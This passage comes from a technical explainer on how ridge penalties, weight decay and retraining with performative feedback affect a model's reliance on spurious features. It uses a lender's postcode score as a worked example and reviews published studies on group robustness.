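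The scale of the postcode score affects both the best λ and how much postcode changes the predictions. Suppose the lender has 20 loans, the noise variance is 1 and ρ is 0.9. If the lender records the postcode score on a scale three times as large, the best λ falls to 0.057, and a rise of one standard deviation in the score moves the average prediction by 0.20. If the scale is a third of the original, the best λ is 0.079 and the same rise moves the average prediction by only 0.07.

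Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, use this effect in neural networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. They train the network to shrink the directions that distinguish groups of training graphs from one another, which they show amounts to a stronger ridge penalty on those directions in the final classifier. On a synthetic benchmark, they also found that an ordinary network learned the core feature early but gave it too little weight. Its accuracy on shifted data rose slowly from 35.4% to 73.0% during training, but accuracy was already 87.5% when they took the network after only 10 passes through the data and refitted its last layer on balanced data.

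### The best penalty under a shift

With 20 loans, a lender who expects the correlation to change would make its predictions worse by choosing a smaller λ than cross-validation selects. The table gives the average squared error, again without the noise in the new outcomes, when the noise variance is 1 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 in the training loans. For the last column, the lender drops postcode and uses the best penalty for income stability alone, 0.05.

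| Correlation among new borrowers | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | Income stability only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| −0.9 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

Without a penalty, the weight on postcode averages zero across samples of loans, with a standard deviation of 0.51. At λ = 0.1, it averages 0.225, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The penalty removes more accidental reliance on postcode than the systematic reliance it adds, and both kinds cause errors once the correlation changes. In this example, λ = 0.1 is the best penalty for every value of r.

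*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that if the true weights are random, with no direction more likely than another, the best λ is the number of features per example divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, whatever the covariance of the new data. For the lender, this is (2/20)/1 = 0.1. Under this assumption, tuning on ordinary held-out data would also find the best penalty for shifted data, but Patil and colleagues warn that the assumption is unrealistic.

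With other true weights, the best λ can depend on the shift and can be negative. A negative ridge penalty rewards large weights, and the solution still exists if λ is not too far below zero. With ample data, ρ = 0.9 and λ = −0.05, the lender's weights would be 1.51 on income stability and −0.49 on postcode.

A negative λ could be useful when a model has more features than examples. Limited data then acts like a penalty even at λ = 0, as in the formula for τ, and a negative λ removes some of that penalty but increases variance. Patil and colleagues show that the best λ can be negative in this case if the noise is low and the new data vary mostly in directions where the true weights are large. In one simulation with 1.5 features per example, the best λ was positive for data like the training data and negative for the shifted data. However, they also prove that the best λ is never negative when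 there are fewer features than examples and only the distribution of the features changes, as it does when postcode and income stability have a new correlation.

The result is different if the relation between features and outcome changes. Patil and colleagues describe a case with half as many features as training examples, where the true weights double in the new data. Shrinking the weights then moves them further from their new values, so the best λ is negative. This is a reason to shrink less, but it does not involve spurious features.

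Patil and colleagues also used ridge regression to predict the value of handwritten digits, and removed more and more digits from the test data. The best λ was 1.03 with no digits removed, 0.48 without the fours, 0 without the threes and fours, and −0.48 without the twos as well. (The value with the ones also removed is printed as 1.44 but is probably −1.44, since the caption describes λ as becoming steadily more negative.) These are the best values in hindsight, and they offer no method for choosing λ without data from the new distribution. Cyffers and colleagues show that if the model also influences that distribution, the best λ depends on the feedback as well.

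### Deleting the spurious feature

In the table above, the lender does best by dropping postcode. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that dropping a spurious feature can reduce accuracy when there are more features than examples, even if the core features determine the outcome exactly and the spurious feature adds no information.

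Their simplest example has one training case. In lending terms, suppose repayment is 2 × income stability + 2 × savings, and the postcode score is income stability + α × savings. The only borrower has an income stability of 1 and savings of 0, so the postcode score is 1 and repayment is 2. Without postcode, the weights that fit this loan with the smallest sum of squares are 2 on income stability and 0 on savings, for a sum of 4. With postcode, they are 1 on income stability, 0 on savings and 1 on the postcode score, for a sum of 2.

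The loan contains no information about savings, but postcode depends on savings, so the second model gives savings an implied weight of α. The true weight is 2, so the second model is more accurate for new borrowers if α is between 0 and 4, and less accurate outside that range. In general, whether deletion helps depends on how the spurious feature and the outcome are related in directions that the training data do not cover.

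Deleting postcode can raise the error for one group of borrowers and lower it for another. Suppose a third core feature, years at the current address, also has a true weight of 2 and was also 0 for the only borrower. Let postcode equal income stability plus twice savings minus twice years at the address. The model with postcode has implied weights of 2 on savings and −2 on years at the address. For borrowers who differ only in savings, deleting postcode raises the squared error from 0 to 4 per unit of variance in savings. For those who differ only in years at the address, it lowers the error from 16 to 4 per unit of variance in years.

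Khani and Liang also prove that a model that uses the spurious feature can be either more or less accurate than one that does not, even when the data are balanced so that the feature is independent of the outcome in both training and test data. Which model is more accurate depends on the core features too.

One experiment tested the effect of deleting a feature, using photographs of celebrities. A small neural network predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick, with or without an extra input for whether the person wore earrings. The network was trained on 1,000 labelled photographs, and the results were averaged over 50 runs.

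| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Deleting the earrings feature lowered average accuracy by one percentage point but raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points. Accuracy fell for the people for whom earrings correctly predicted lipstick. In a separate experiment on detecting toxic comments, removing words such as "gay" and "black" lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments and rose by 19 points on harmless ones.

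These experiments support the effect more strongly than the mechanism. With 1,000 photographs, the network probably could not recognise lipstick reliably, so the earrings input may have supplied information that the network failed to extract from the image. Deleting that input would then lower accuracy even without any bias towards small weights. In another experiment, on pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two models shrank as the training data grew, but both explanations predict this.

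Deleting one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. In a small example with two positively related spurious features, deleting one raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. In the photographs, removing hair colour as an input while keeping earrings reduced accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% for people who wore only earrings.

As a remedy, Khani and Liang propose using a model that has the spurious feature to label many new, unlabelled cases, then training a second model on those labels without the feature. In their linear theory, the second model makes the same predictions as the first as long as the spurious feature keeps its relation to the core ones, but its predictions do not change if the spurious feature changes alone. With 50,000 unlabelled photographs, the second model's average accuracy was 83.2%, close to that of the first model, which had earrings as an input. For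 people who wore only earrings, accuracy rose from 33.3% with the first model to 58.7% with the second, an improvement that the linear theory did not predict.

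## When does stronger regularisation reduce reliance instead?

A ridge penalty makes the lender's model rely on postcode when it otherwise would not. But researchers have often reported that neural networks are more accurate on minority groups when regularised more strongly. Whether this contradicts the ridge result depends on what else they changed and on what the network would have learned with a weaker penalty.

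### Strong penalties with group-robust training

The best-known evidence comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). It compares standard training, which minimises the average loss, with group-robust training, which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. Each group is a combination of a label and a value of the spurious feature, so group-robust training requires that value for every training example.

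They used three datasets. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the celebrity photographs mentioned earlier, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction.

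With the usual settings, the networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Both training losses were therefore close to zero, so group-robust training did little to favour a different solution. Sagawa and colleagues then increased the ridge penalty from 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. In separate runs, they stopped training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

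| Dataset | Training | Usual settings | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds | Group-robust | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA | Group-robust | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | – | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI | Group-robust | 66.4% | – | 77.7% |

The strong penalty helped only with group-robust training. Under standard training, it lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets, although average accuracy stayed above 95%. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty gave similar or worse results even with group-robust training. The penalty accounts for only part of the improvement on Waterbirds, because group-robust training was already 17 points better than standard training at the usual settings.

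A version of the lender's example shows how one penalty can have opposite effects. Suppose income stability is 1 or −1, the postcode score is 3 or −3, and the two have the same sign for 95% of borrowers, so their correlation is 0.9. Repayment equals income stability. Without a penalty, both kinds of training put all the weight on income stability. With standard training at λ = 1, income stability contributes 0.21 to the prediction for a steady earner in a badly scored postcode, and postcode contributes −0.64, so the prediction has the wrong sign.

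Group-robust training minimises the largest group error plus the penalty. Any weight on postcode raises the error for either borrowers whose scores agree or borrowers whose scores disagree, so the best weight is zero. The weight on income stability is 0.5, and every prediction has the right sign.

This small model cannot memorise individual borrowers, but a large network can, and the penalty makes memorising harder. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, standard training classified only 36% of the worst group's training images correctly, while group-robust training classified 97.5% correctly. Standard training misclassified many of the rare images because they hardly affect the average loss.

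### Tuning the penalty in standard training

Standard training can do much better than it does in the table. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, penalty strength and batch size for each method and dataset, and also chose when to stop training. With the best settings, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Just Train Twice, which trains one network briefly and then trains another with more weight on the first one's mistakes, reached 85.6% and 75.6%.

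These results depended on group labels in the validation data, which Idrissi and colleagues used to choose the settings. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of standard training was 15.6 points lower on average across four datasets. The results show that good settings exist, but because the researchers tuned all the settings together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

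Worst-group accuracy is also an imperfect measure of reliance, since a model can do badly on a group simply because that group's label is rare. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, toxicity is correlated with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims, and only 11% of the comments are toxic. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without using information about those mentions, raised worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 67.5%.

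Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. They argue that a model relying on a spurious feature has larger margins on examples that fit the correlation than on exceptions. A high learning rate and strong weight decay make training unstable, which stops the margins from growing and keeps them similar in the two groups.

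They support this by comparing two runs. In the run with the higher learning rate and stronger decay, the best network came from the thirteenth pass through the data. Its loss was about 0.4 on both the exceptions and the other examples, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.7 if all margins are equal. In the other run, the exceptions had a higher loss. This fits the explanation, but both settings changed at once, so we can't isolate the effect of weight decay or conclude that similar margins caused the improvement.

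Very strong weight decay can also be used to make a model rely on a spurious feature on purpose. Correct-n-Contrast, a two-stage method, trains its first network to rely on the spurious feature and uses that network's predictions to identify the exceptions. According to Puli and colleagues, its published performance on Waterbirds requires unusually strong weight decay in the first stage, such as a value of 1. The network then relies on the background without memorising the exceptions. This agrees with the fall from 60.0% to 21.3% that Sagawa and colleagues saw with a penalty of 1.

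### Losses that control the margin

If unequal margins cause the problem, a loss can discourage them directly. Puli and colleagues tested four such losses, including the squared-output penalty mentioned earlier, which adds (κ/2) × margin² to the logistic loss. The total loss is lowest at a specific margin, about 1.63 when κ = 0.1.

If the core feature equals the label, a classifier can use it to give every example a margin of 1.63. Adding weight on a spurious feature would raise the margins of matching examples above 1.63 and lower those of exceptions below it, which increases the loss for both. Under the logistic loss alone, the larger margins would reduce the loss for the matching examples, which are the majority.

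A classifier could also equalise the margins by memorising examples. The proof that a classifier with equal margins uses only the core input rules this out by assuming fewer inputs than examples. It does not cover the networks in the experiments, which had more weights than examples. Puli and colleagues also trained these networks with weight decay, which can affect which equal-margin solution they reach.

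The next table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over two runs. For the first two rows, the researchers chose settings using group labels in the validation data. For the last two, they used only the ordinary labels.

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, tuned with group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Squared-output penalty, tuned with group labels | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
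| Standard, tuned without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Squared-output penalty, tuned without group labels | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

All four losses beat standard training on every dataset, with or without group labels. The improvement without group labels is probably more useful, because developers can't label a spurious feature they haven't identified.

The size of the advantage is less certain, because there were only two runs and the standard deviation for standard training on CelebA was 9.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues tuned standard training and reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, higher than any of the margin-control losses. The two studies used different optimisers, so their figures are not directly comparable, but part of the gap between 70.8% and 80.5% may be due to the settings used for standard training.

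### A weight-decay sweep with an injected shortcut

The studies above mostly changed several settings together, but Truong and Truong varied weight decay by itself in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, a March 2026 preprint from a private company. They gave each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 its own border colour, then added the matching border to 95% of the training images and a border of a random wrong colour to the rest. They tested the networks on images without borders.

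Their theory is that a network first learns a solution that uses the border and has large weights, and that weight decay gradually moves it to a solution that uses the object and has smaller weights. The theory predicts that the network will keep relying on the border under weak decay, stop after a delay under intermediate decay, and learn little under strong decay. The table gives accuracy on images without borders.

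| Network | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-layer network | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18 with batch normalisation | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |

The paper is inconsistent about its main sweep, which tested a six-layer network with seven penalties. According to a figure caption, accuracy peaks near 58% under intermediate decay, but in the ranges given in the text and shown here, accuracy is highest under weak decay. Accuracy does peak at the middle penalty in the two ResNet-18 sweeps, but they cover only three penalties (0.01, 0.1 and 1).

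Accuracy without borders is also an indirect measure of reliance, since it falls under strong decay partly because the network learns less about everything. The size of the weights is no better a measure. In a third version of ResNet-18, with a different kind of normalisation, the squared weights shrank by 67% from their peak, almost the same as the 66% with batch normalisation, but accuracy was only 50.5%.

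The strength of the correlation had a clearer effect. At a penalty of 0.1, accuracy without borders fell from 78.2% when half the training borders matched the label to 58.5% when 95% did, and to 10.2%, about chance, when all of them did. With no exceptions in the training data, a network that uses only the border has no errors to correct.

The benefit did not extend to more realistic data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 10% for penalties from 0.0001 to 1. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy fell slightly from 89.1% to 87.0% as the penalty increased. Truong and Truong suggest this happened because the spurious and core solutions did not clearly differ in weight size.

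That difference is central to their theory, but the paper contradicts itself about which solution has larger weights. The main definition gives the spurious solution larger weights, while two later passages give it smaller ones. In the maximum-margin analysis described earlier, the spurious solution had smaller weights, in which case weight decay would favour it.

### Rare spurious patterns

The evidence that weight decay helps is better when the spurious feature itself is rare. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in one corner, to a few training images of a single class. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1.

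Networks learned the strongest pattern, random noise covering the whole image, from just one to three altered images among at least 50,000. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem. Ten training examples had a significant effect in five of nine trials with natural photographs, where the spurious feature was a setting such as autumn or grass.

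Weight decay reduced the networks' response to the pattern but never removed it completely. It also improved accuracy on test images that contained the pattern, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Limiting the size of the gradient at each training step helped only when it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a ridge penalty suppresses features that appear in few examples. To see this in the lender's model, suppose 10 of 10,000 borrowers applied on New Year's Day, and by chance their repayment scores averaged 0.5 more than income stability predicts. Least squares would give a New Year's Day indicator a weight of about 0.5. A ridge penalty of λ = 0.01 multiplies that weight by

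0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01)

which is 0.09, because the indicator applies to only one borrower in a thousand. The weight falls to 0.045, while the weight on income stability falls only to 0.99. Postcode is different because every borrower has a score and it can make up for the shrunken weight on income stability.

### Penalties aimed at particular features

A developer who knows that a feature is core can exempt it from the penalty. If the lender penalises only postcode, its weight is the least-squares weight multiplied by

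(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + λ)

With ample data, the least-squares weight on postcode is zero, and penalising only postcode keeps it at zero. With 20 loans, ρ = 0.9 and a noise variance of 1, a penalty of λ = 1 reduces the standard deviation of that weight from 0.51 to 0.08. The economist discussed earlier penalised income stability instead of postcode, which increased the model's reliance on postcode.

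But developers rarely know every core feature. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) generated data with two known core features, two unknown ones and one spurious one. They applied ridge and lasso penalties to all but the known core features, because a developer could not tell the unknown core features from the spurious one.

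The penalties removed the reliance when the spurious feature was correlated only with the known core features, but not when it was also correlated with the unknown ones. In the second case, ridge spread weight over the unknown and spurious features, while lasso put all of that weight on the spurious feature, which could substitute for two core features at once.

The earlier example with savings, in which postcode is correlated with both core features, shows the same pattern. If the lender knows only that income stability is core and applies a ridge penalty of 0.1 to savings and postcode, postcode gets a weight of 0.13, compared with 0.24 when the penalty applies to all three features. Raising the penalty on savings and postcode to λ = 1 reduces the weight on savings, a core feature, to 0.44 and increases the weight on postcode to 0.21.

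This conflicts with a proposition in the same paper that a ridge penalty never increases the size of the weight on a spurious feature. The proof shows that ridge shrinks each independent direction in the data, but then relies on treating those directions as individual features. Shrinking the sum and the difference of two scores by different amounts can increase the weight on one of the scores, as it does for postcode. In Hong and colleagues' own simulations, ridge also increased reliance on the spurious feature when it was correlated with unknown core features.

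Another method they tested sets each feature's penalty in inverse proportion to an estimate of its causal effect on the outcome. If income stability has a penalty of λ_c and postcode a penalty of λ_s, the weight on postcode with ample data is

w_s = ρλ_c / ((1 + λ_c)(1 + λ_s) − ρ²)

Penalising income stability makes the model rely on postcode, and penalising postcode reduces that reliance. With ρ = 0.9, λ_c = 0.1 and λ_s = 100, the weight on postcode is only 0.0008. If the lender got its estimates the wrong way round and swapped the two penalties, the weight on postcode would be 0.82 and the weight on income stability would be almost zero.

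This method worked on all the synthetic data, but the researchers had supplied the spurious feature's effect as 0.001 and every other effect as 1. The test shows that the penalty works when the effect estimates are right, but not whether a developer could obtain such estimates.

On coloured digits, penalties of a suitable strength removed most of the reliance on colour. On MultiNLI, penalties above 0.01 reduced reliance on negation words but also made the predictions worse. The penalties were also less effective on hospital records. There, the researchers had constructed the spurious features from the outcome itself, which was how long a patient stayed in intensive care.

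### When the penalty favours the core feature

When least squares would have used the core feature alone, an equal penalty on both features can only increase reliance on the spurious one. But a large network may already rely on the spurious feature with almost no penalty, and a stronger penalty then also penalises the weights that memorise the exceptions.

The rough calculation for Puli and colleagues' data can be extended to show when the smallest weights favour the core input. Let B be the scale of the spurious input, k the number of exceptions and m the number of noise inputs. If the core input contributes a to the margin of a matching example and the spurious input contributes b, memorising an exception means raising its margin by 2b. This adds about 4b²/m to the sum of squared weights. The sum is smallest when

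a/b = 1/B² + 4k/m

With B = 10, one exception and 300 noise inputs, the ratio is 0.02, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the spurious input. With 20 exceptions it is 0.28, and with one exception and B = 0.5 it is about 4. A smaller-scale spurious feature, more exceptions or fewer inputs with which to memorise them all shift the advantage towards the core feature. (This ignores the effect of memorising one exception on the margins of the others, so it is only reasonable when exceptions are few.)

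If the penalty is strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, the training loss determines which examples the model gets wrong. In the lender's example with postcode scores of 3 and −3, a model with standard training predicts the wrong sign for the exceptions once λ exceeds 0.24. If 20% of borrowers were exceptions instead of 5%, this would not happen until λ exceeded 1.3.

The effect of training length also depends on the loss. Standard training tends to learn a large-scale spurious feature first, which may be why early stopping left worst-group accuracy at 6.7% on Waterbirds. Sampling all groups at the same rate removes the correlation between the spurious feature and the label, and early stopping can then help. In a synthetic example with 1,200 noise inputs, Idrissi and colleagues found that a classifier trained this way relied on the core feature if they stopped training at the right time,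 but its worst-group accuracy declined with further training. Discarding examples until the groups were equal in size also made the classifier rely on the core feature, and across their experiments this method was more stable during long training.

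## Can feedback strengthen a spurious feature when the model is retrained?

Cyffers and colleagues study ridge regression with performative feedback, where outcomes respond to the weights of the deployed model. The learner fits each new model to the outcomes that the last one produced. With plenty of data, this setup can be solved exactly, and in the lender example feedback can nearly triple the weight that ridge regression puts on postcode. Cyffers and colleagues' general results are about prediction error, on which feedback on spurious features has a much smaller effect.

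### How outcomes respond to the model

Let x be a borrower's features, θ* the true weights and θ the weights of the deployed model. The outcome is

y = x·θ* + x·Dθ + noise

The true weights are zero on every spurious feature. The diagonal matrix D contains the feedback strengths, b for each core feature and c for each spurious one, all between −1 and 1. The model does not change the features, so the feedback changes only how they relate to the outcome.

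For the lender's two features, this becomes

y = (1 + b w_c) x_c + c w_s x_s + noise

Suppose c is 0.5 and the deployed model has a weight of 0.2 on postcode. Among borrowers with the same income stability, those whose postcode score is one standard deviation higher will then have repayment scores 0.1 higher on average, because the lender charged them less.

With ample data, the next model is the ridge solution from before, with θ* replaced by the weights that now describe the outcomes:

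θ_k = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Σ (θ* + Dθ_{k−1})

At a fixed point, θ_k and θ_{k−1} are the same vector, θ∞. Multiplying both sides by Σ + λI and then by Σ⁻¹ gives (I + λΣ⁻¹)θ∞ = θ* + Dθ∞, so

θ∞ = (I + λΣ⁻¹ − D)⁻¹ θ*

Retraining reaches this point from any starting model, because every feedback strength is below 1 in size. (Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence for a wider class of problems in which the data react weakly enough.)

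### The lender's two features

Cyffers and colleagues do not work through a two-feature case, but the numbers follow from their formula. Let ρ = 0.9, λ = 0.1 and b = 0, so that only the postcode part of the prediction affects outcomes. Each round of retraining then gives

new w_s = 0.225 + 0.725c × old w_s

new w_c = 0.725 + 0.225c × old w_s

The 0.225 is the weight that the penalty shifts from income stability to postcode in every round. The other term comes from feedback. The old model gave postcode a real effect of c times its weight, and ridge assigns 72.5% of that effect to postcode and 22.5% to income stability.

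If the first loans come from before any model was deployed, the weights are:

| | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w_s, first model | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| w_s, second model | 0.225 | 0.307 | 0.372 |
| w_s, third model | 0.225 | 0.336 | 0.468 |
| w_s, fixed point | 0.225 | 0.353 | 0.647 |
| w_c, fixed point | 0.725 | 0.765 | 0.856 |
| w_s / w_c, fixed point | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

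The increase changes who gets a loan. Without feedback, the lender refuses an applicant whose income stability is one standard deviation above average only if their postcode score is at least 3.2 standard deviations below average. At the fixed point, this threshold falls to 2.2 for c = 0.5 and 1.3 for c = 0.9.

Feedback can also weaken the reliance. If it is self-negating, with c = −0.5, the weight on postcode settles at 0.165.

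The ratio of the weights at the fixed point is

w_s / w_c = ρλ / ((1 − c)(1 − ρ²) + λ)

Ridge without feedback would give the same ratio if the penalty were λ/(1 − c). Feedback of 0.9 therefore has the same effect on the lender's ranking of applicants as raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1. The ratio still cannot exceed ρ as long as c is below 1.

The feedback strength b does not appear in the ratio, because feedback on the core feature raises both weights in the same proportion. This feedback can still increase the weight on postcode. That weight settles at 0.353 both with b = 0.5 and c = 0 and with b = 0 and c = 0.5, but the weight on income stability is 1.137 in the first case and 0.765 in the second.

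A real borrower pays one interest rate, which depends on the whole prediction. Repayment would therefore probably respond in the same way to the parts of the prediction that come from income stability and postcode, making b and c equal. If both are 0.5, the weights settle at 1.238 on income stability and 0.571 on postcode, and the ratio is again 0.46. Setting b to zero makes the effect of c easier to see but describes a lender less realistically.

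### Where the first weight on postcode comes from

Without a penalty, the same calculation gives

new w_s = c × old w_s

If the first model has no weight on postcode, no later model will have any, whatever c is. If an earlier penalised model relied on postcode and the lender then drops the penalty, the reliance fades, taking about seven rounds to halve at c = 0.9. In this example, the penalty creates the reliance and feedback enlarges it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies more generally when retraining recovers the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model.

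Sampling noise can also put weight on postcode by chance, although Bombari and Mondelli show that without a penalty this weight averages to zero. With feedback, part of the weight carries over into the next round's data, which also contain new noise. Suppose the lender collects 20 new loans per round and the noise variance is 1. The weight on postcode has a standard deviation of 0.51 in the first round. After many rounds, the standard deviation is 0.59 for c = 0.5 and 1.18 for c = 0.9. The average weight over many lenders would still be zero, but an individual lender's model could give postcode a large positive or negative weight for several rounds.

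Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove a similar result for a simpler task, which is to estimate an average that moves by μ times the deployed estimate. If each round uses N new observations with variance σ² in each of d dimensions, the expected squared distance from the fixed point approaches

(dσ²/N) × 1/(1 − μ²)

More rounds do not reduce this error. Kabra and Patel give two remedies. The learner can collect more observations in each successive round, or it can penalise distance from the previous estimate, with a penalty that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The second remedy makes each new estimate roughly a running average over all the rounds, so the chance errors cancel out. This remedy would probably suit the lender better than ridge, because penalising distance from the last model does not permanently shift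 weight onto postcode.

Feedback can also create reliance by itself if it crosses from one feature to another. D is diagonal in the model above, so a weight on income stability cannot make postcode matter. But suppose the lender charges high rates to people with unstable incomes, and these payments take so much money out of their neighbourhoods that local businesses close and neighbours fall behind too. Postcode then predicts repayment because of the weight on income stability. If a weight of 1 on income stability gives postcode an effect of 0.1, and b = 0, the unpenalised weight on postcode settles at

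0.1 / (1 − c)

which is 0.2 for c = 0.5 and 1 for c = 0.9. Postcode counts as spurious here only because the definition refers to the world before the lender acted. The formula for the fixed point still applies when D is not diagonal, provided that retraining converges.

### Why the published results show a smaller effect

Cyffers and colleagues do not report how the weight on spurious features changes. They measure the excess error, which is the squared error on data with no model deployed, minus the noise variance. With ample data, they approximate it by assuming that both the feedback and the penalty are weak. For the lender's two features, their leading-order formula becomes

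b² − 2λb + λ²/(1 − ρ²)

The strength c does not appear. Feedback on postcode acts on the weight that the deployed model gives postcode, which is already small if λ is small, whereas feedback on income stability acts on a weight close to 1. In the next approximation, c appears only in a product with both b and λ, so c has no effect there either if b = 0.

The exact error for the lender behaves very differently. With b = 0, it rises from 0.015 at c = 0 to 0.030 at c = 0.5 and 0.272 at c = 0.9.

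The formulas fail here because they are accurate only when D − λΣ⁻¹ is small. The largest eigenvalue of λΣ⁻¹ is λ divided by the smallest variance in any direction. For the lender, that smallest variance is 0.1, which is the variance of the difference between the two scores divided by √2. The eigenvalue is therefore 1, which is not small. Even without feedback, the leading-order formula gives an error of 0.053, over three times the true value.

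The approximation works much better when the correlation and the feedback are weak. At ρ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, raising c from 0 to 0.2 increases the weight on postcode by about a fifth, from 0.027 to 0.033. The error stays at 0.009, so a test that measures only error would not detect the increased reliance on postcode.

Cyffers and colleagues also analyse the overparameterised case, with more features than training examples. The weights then vary from sample to sample, but the researchers prove that the excess error after two rounds is close to a formula that depends only on the true weights, the covariance matrix, the feedback, the penalty, the noise variance and the ratio of features to examples. The formula omits terms of the order of the squared feedback strength. Each extra round of retraining adds another power of D, so to this accuracy the process settles after two rounds. This approximation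 is reasonable for weak feedback, but for the lender with ample data and c = 0.9, the weight on postcode is 0.372 after two rounds and eventually settles at 0.647.

To separate the effects of b and c, they then assume that each core feature has a small correlation ρ with one spurious feature and is uncorrelated with everything else. The average feedback on spurious features, c̄, then affects the error only through c̄ρ². The factor ρ² is 0.09 at ρ = 0.3 and would be 0.81 at the lender's ρ = 0.9. But the formula omits terms in ρ⁴, and ρ⁴ would be 0.66 for the lender, so the formula is of little use for such strong correlations.

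The effect is small according to their formulas. Suppose there are twice as many features as examples, the signal has variance 1, the noise has variance 0.49, and the learner uses the best penalty. The excess error is then about 0.7. Raising the average feedback on core features, b̄, from 0 to 0.2 lowers the error by about 0.012. Raising c̄ by the same amount at ρ = 0.3 lowers the error by about 0.002.

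Positive feedback on a spurious feature lowers the error because, with so few examples, the weights on the core features are much too small. Extra weight on the spurious features partly makes up for this while the old correlation holds, as postcode did for the lender. Cyffers and colleagues remove the model's influence from their test data but do not change the correlation between core and spurious features, so their lower error is not evidence that the model relies less on spurious features.

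### The best penalty under feedback

Feedback on core features is a reason to use a penalty even when data are plentiful. If the lender had only income stability as an input, unpenalised retraining would settle at a weight of 1/(1 − b). At b = 0.2 this is 1.25, although the true weight is 1. With a penalty of λ, the weight would settle at 1/(1 + λ − b), so λ = 0.2 would bring it back to 1.

With many features, Cyffers and colleagues find that the best penalty is approximately

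λ* = b̄ d / trace(S₁)

where d is the number of core features and S₁ is the block of Σ⁻¹ that belongs to them. The best penalty is proportional to the average feedback on core features. If the feedback is self-negating, b̄ is negative and so is the best λ, because the weights are too small and the learner should enlarge them.

A single λ cannot correct every weight unless all of them need the same correction. The error falls to zero only if the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and b is the same for every core feature. If the features are uncorrelated but b varies, the remaining error is the variance of b across the core features.

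For core and spurious features in pairs with correlation ρ, the formula gives λ* = b̄(1 − ρ²). A strong correlation reduces the best penalty, because part of what the penalty removes from the core feature reappears on the spurious one. But for the lender this formula is inaccurate. With ρ = 0.9, b = 0.2 and c = 0, it gives λ = 0.04, whereas the λ that minimises the exact error is about 0.15. (Cyffers and colleagues' own simulations, which compute the error without this approximation, show only a mild effect of correlation on the best penalty.)

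The next table gives the lender's exact excess error at b = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9, on data with no model deployed.

| λ | c = 0 | c = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| 0.6 | 0.061 | 0.038 |

Without feedback on postcode, a penalty of 0.1 removes about two thirds of the error. With feedback (c = 0.5), the same penalty nearly doubles the error, because feedback enlarges the weight that the penalty puts on postcode. A much larger penalty helps, since it shrinks both weights enough to limit the feedback. Cyffers and colleagues' higher-order formula gives the simpler rule that the penalty should be slightly lighter when feedback on spurious features is positive. In their simulations at ρ = 0.5, such feedback lowers the best penalty only a little.

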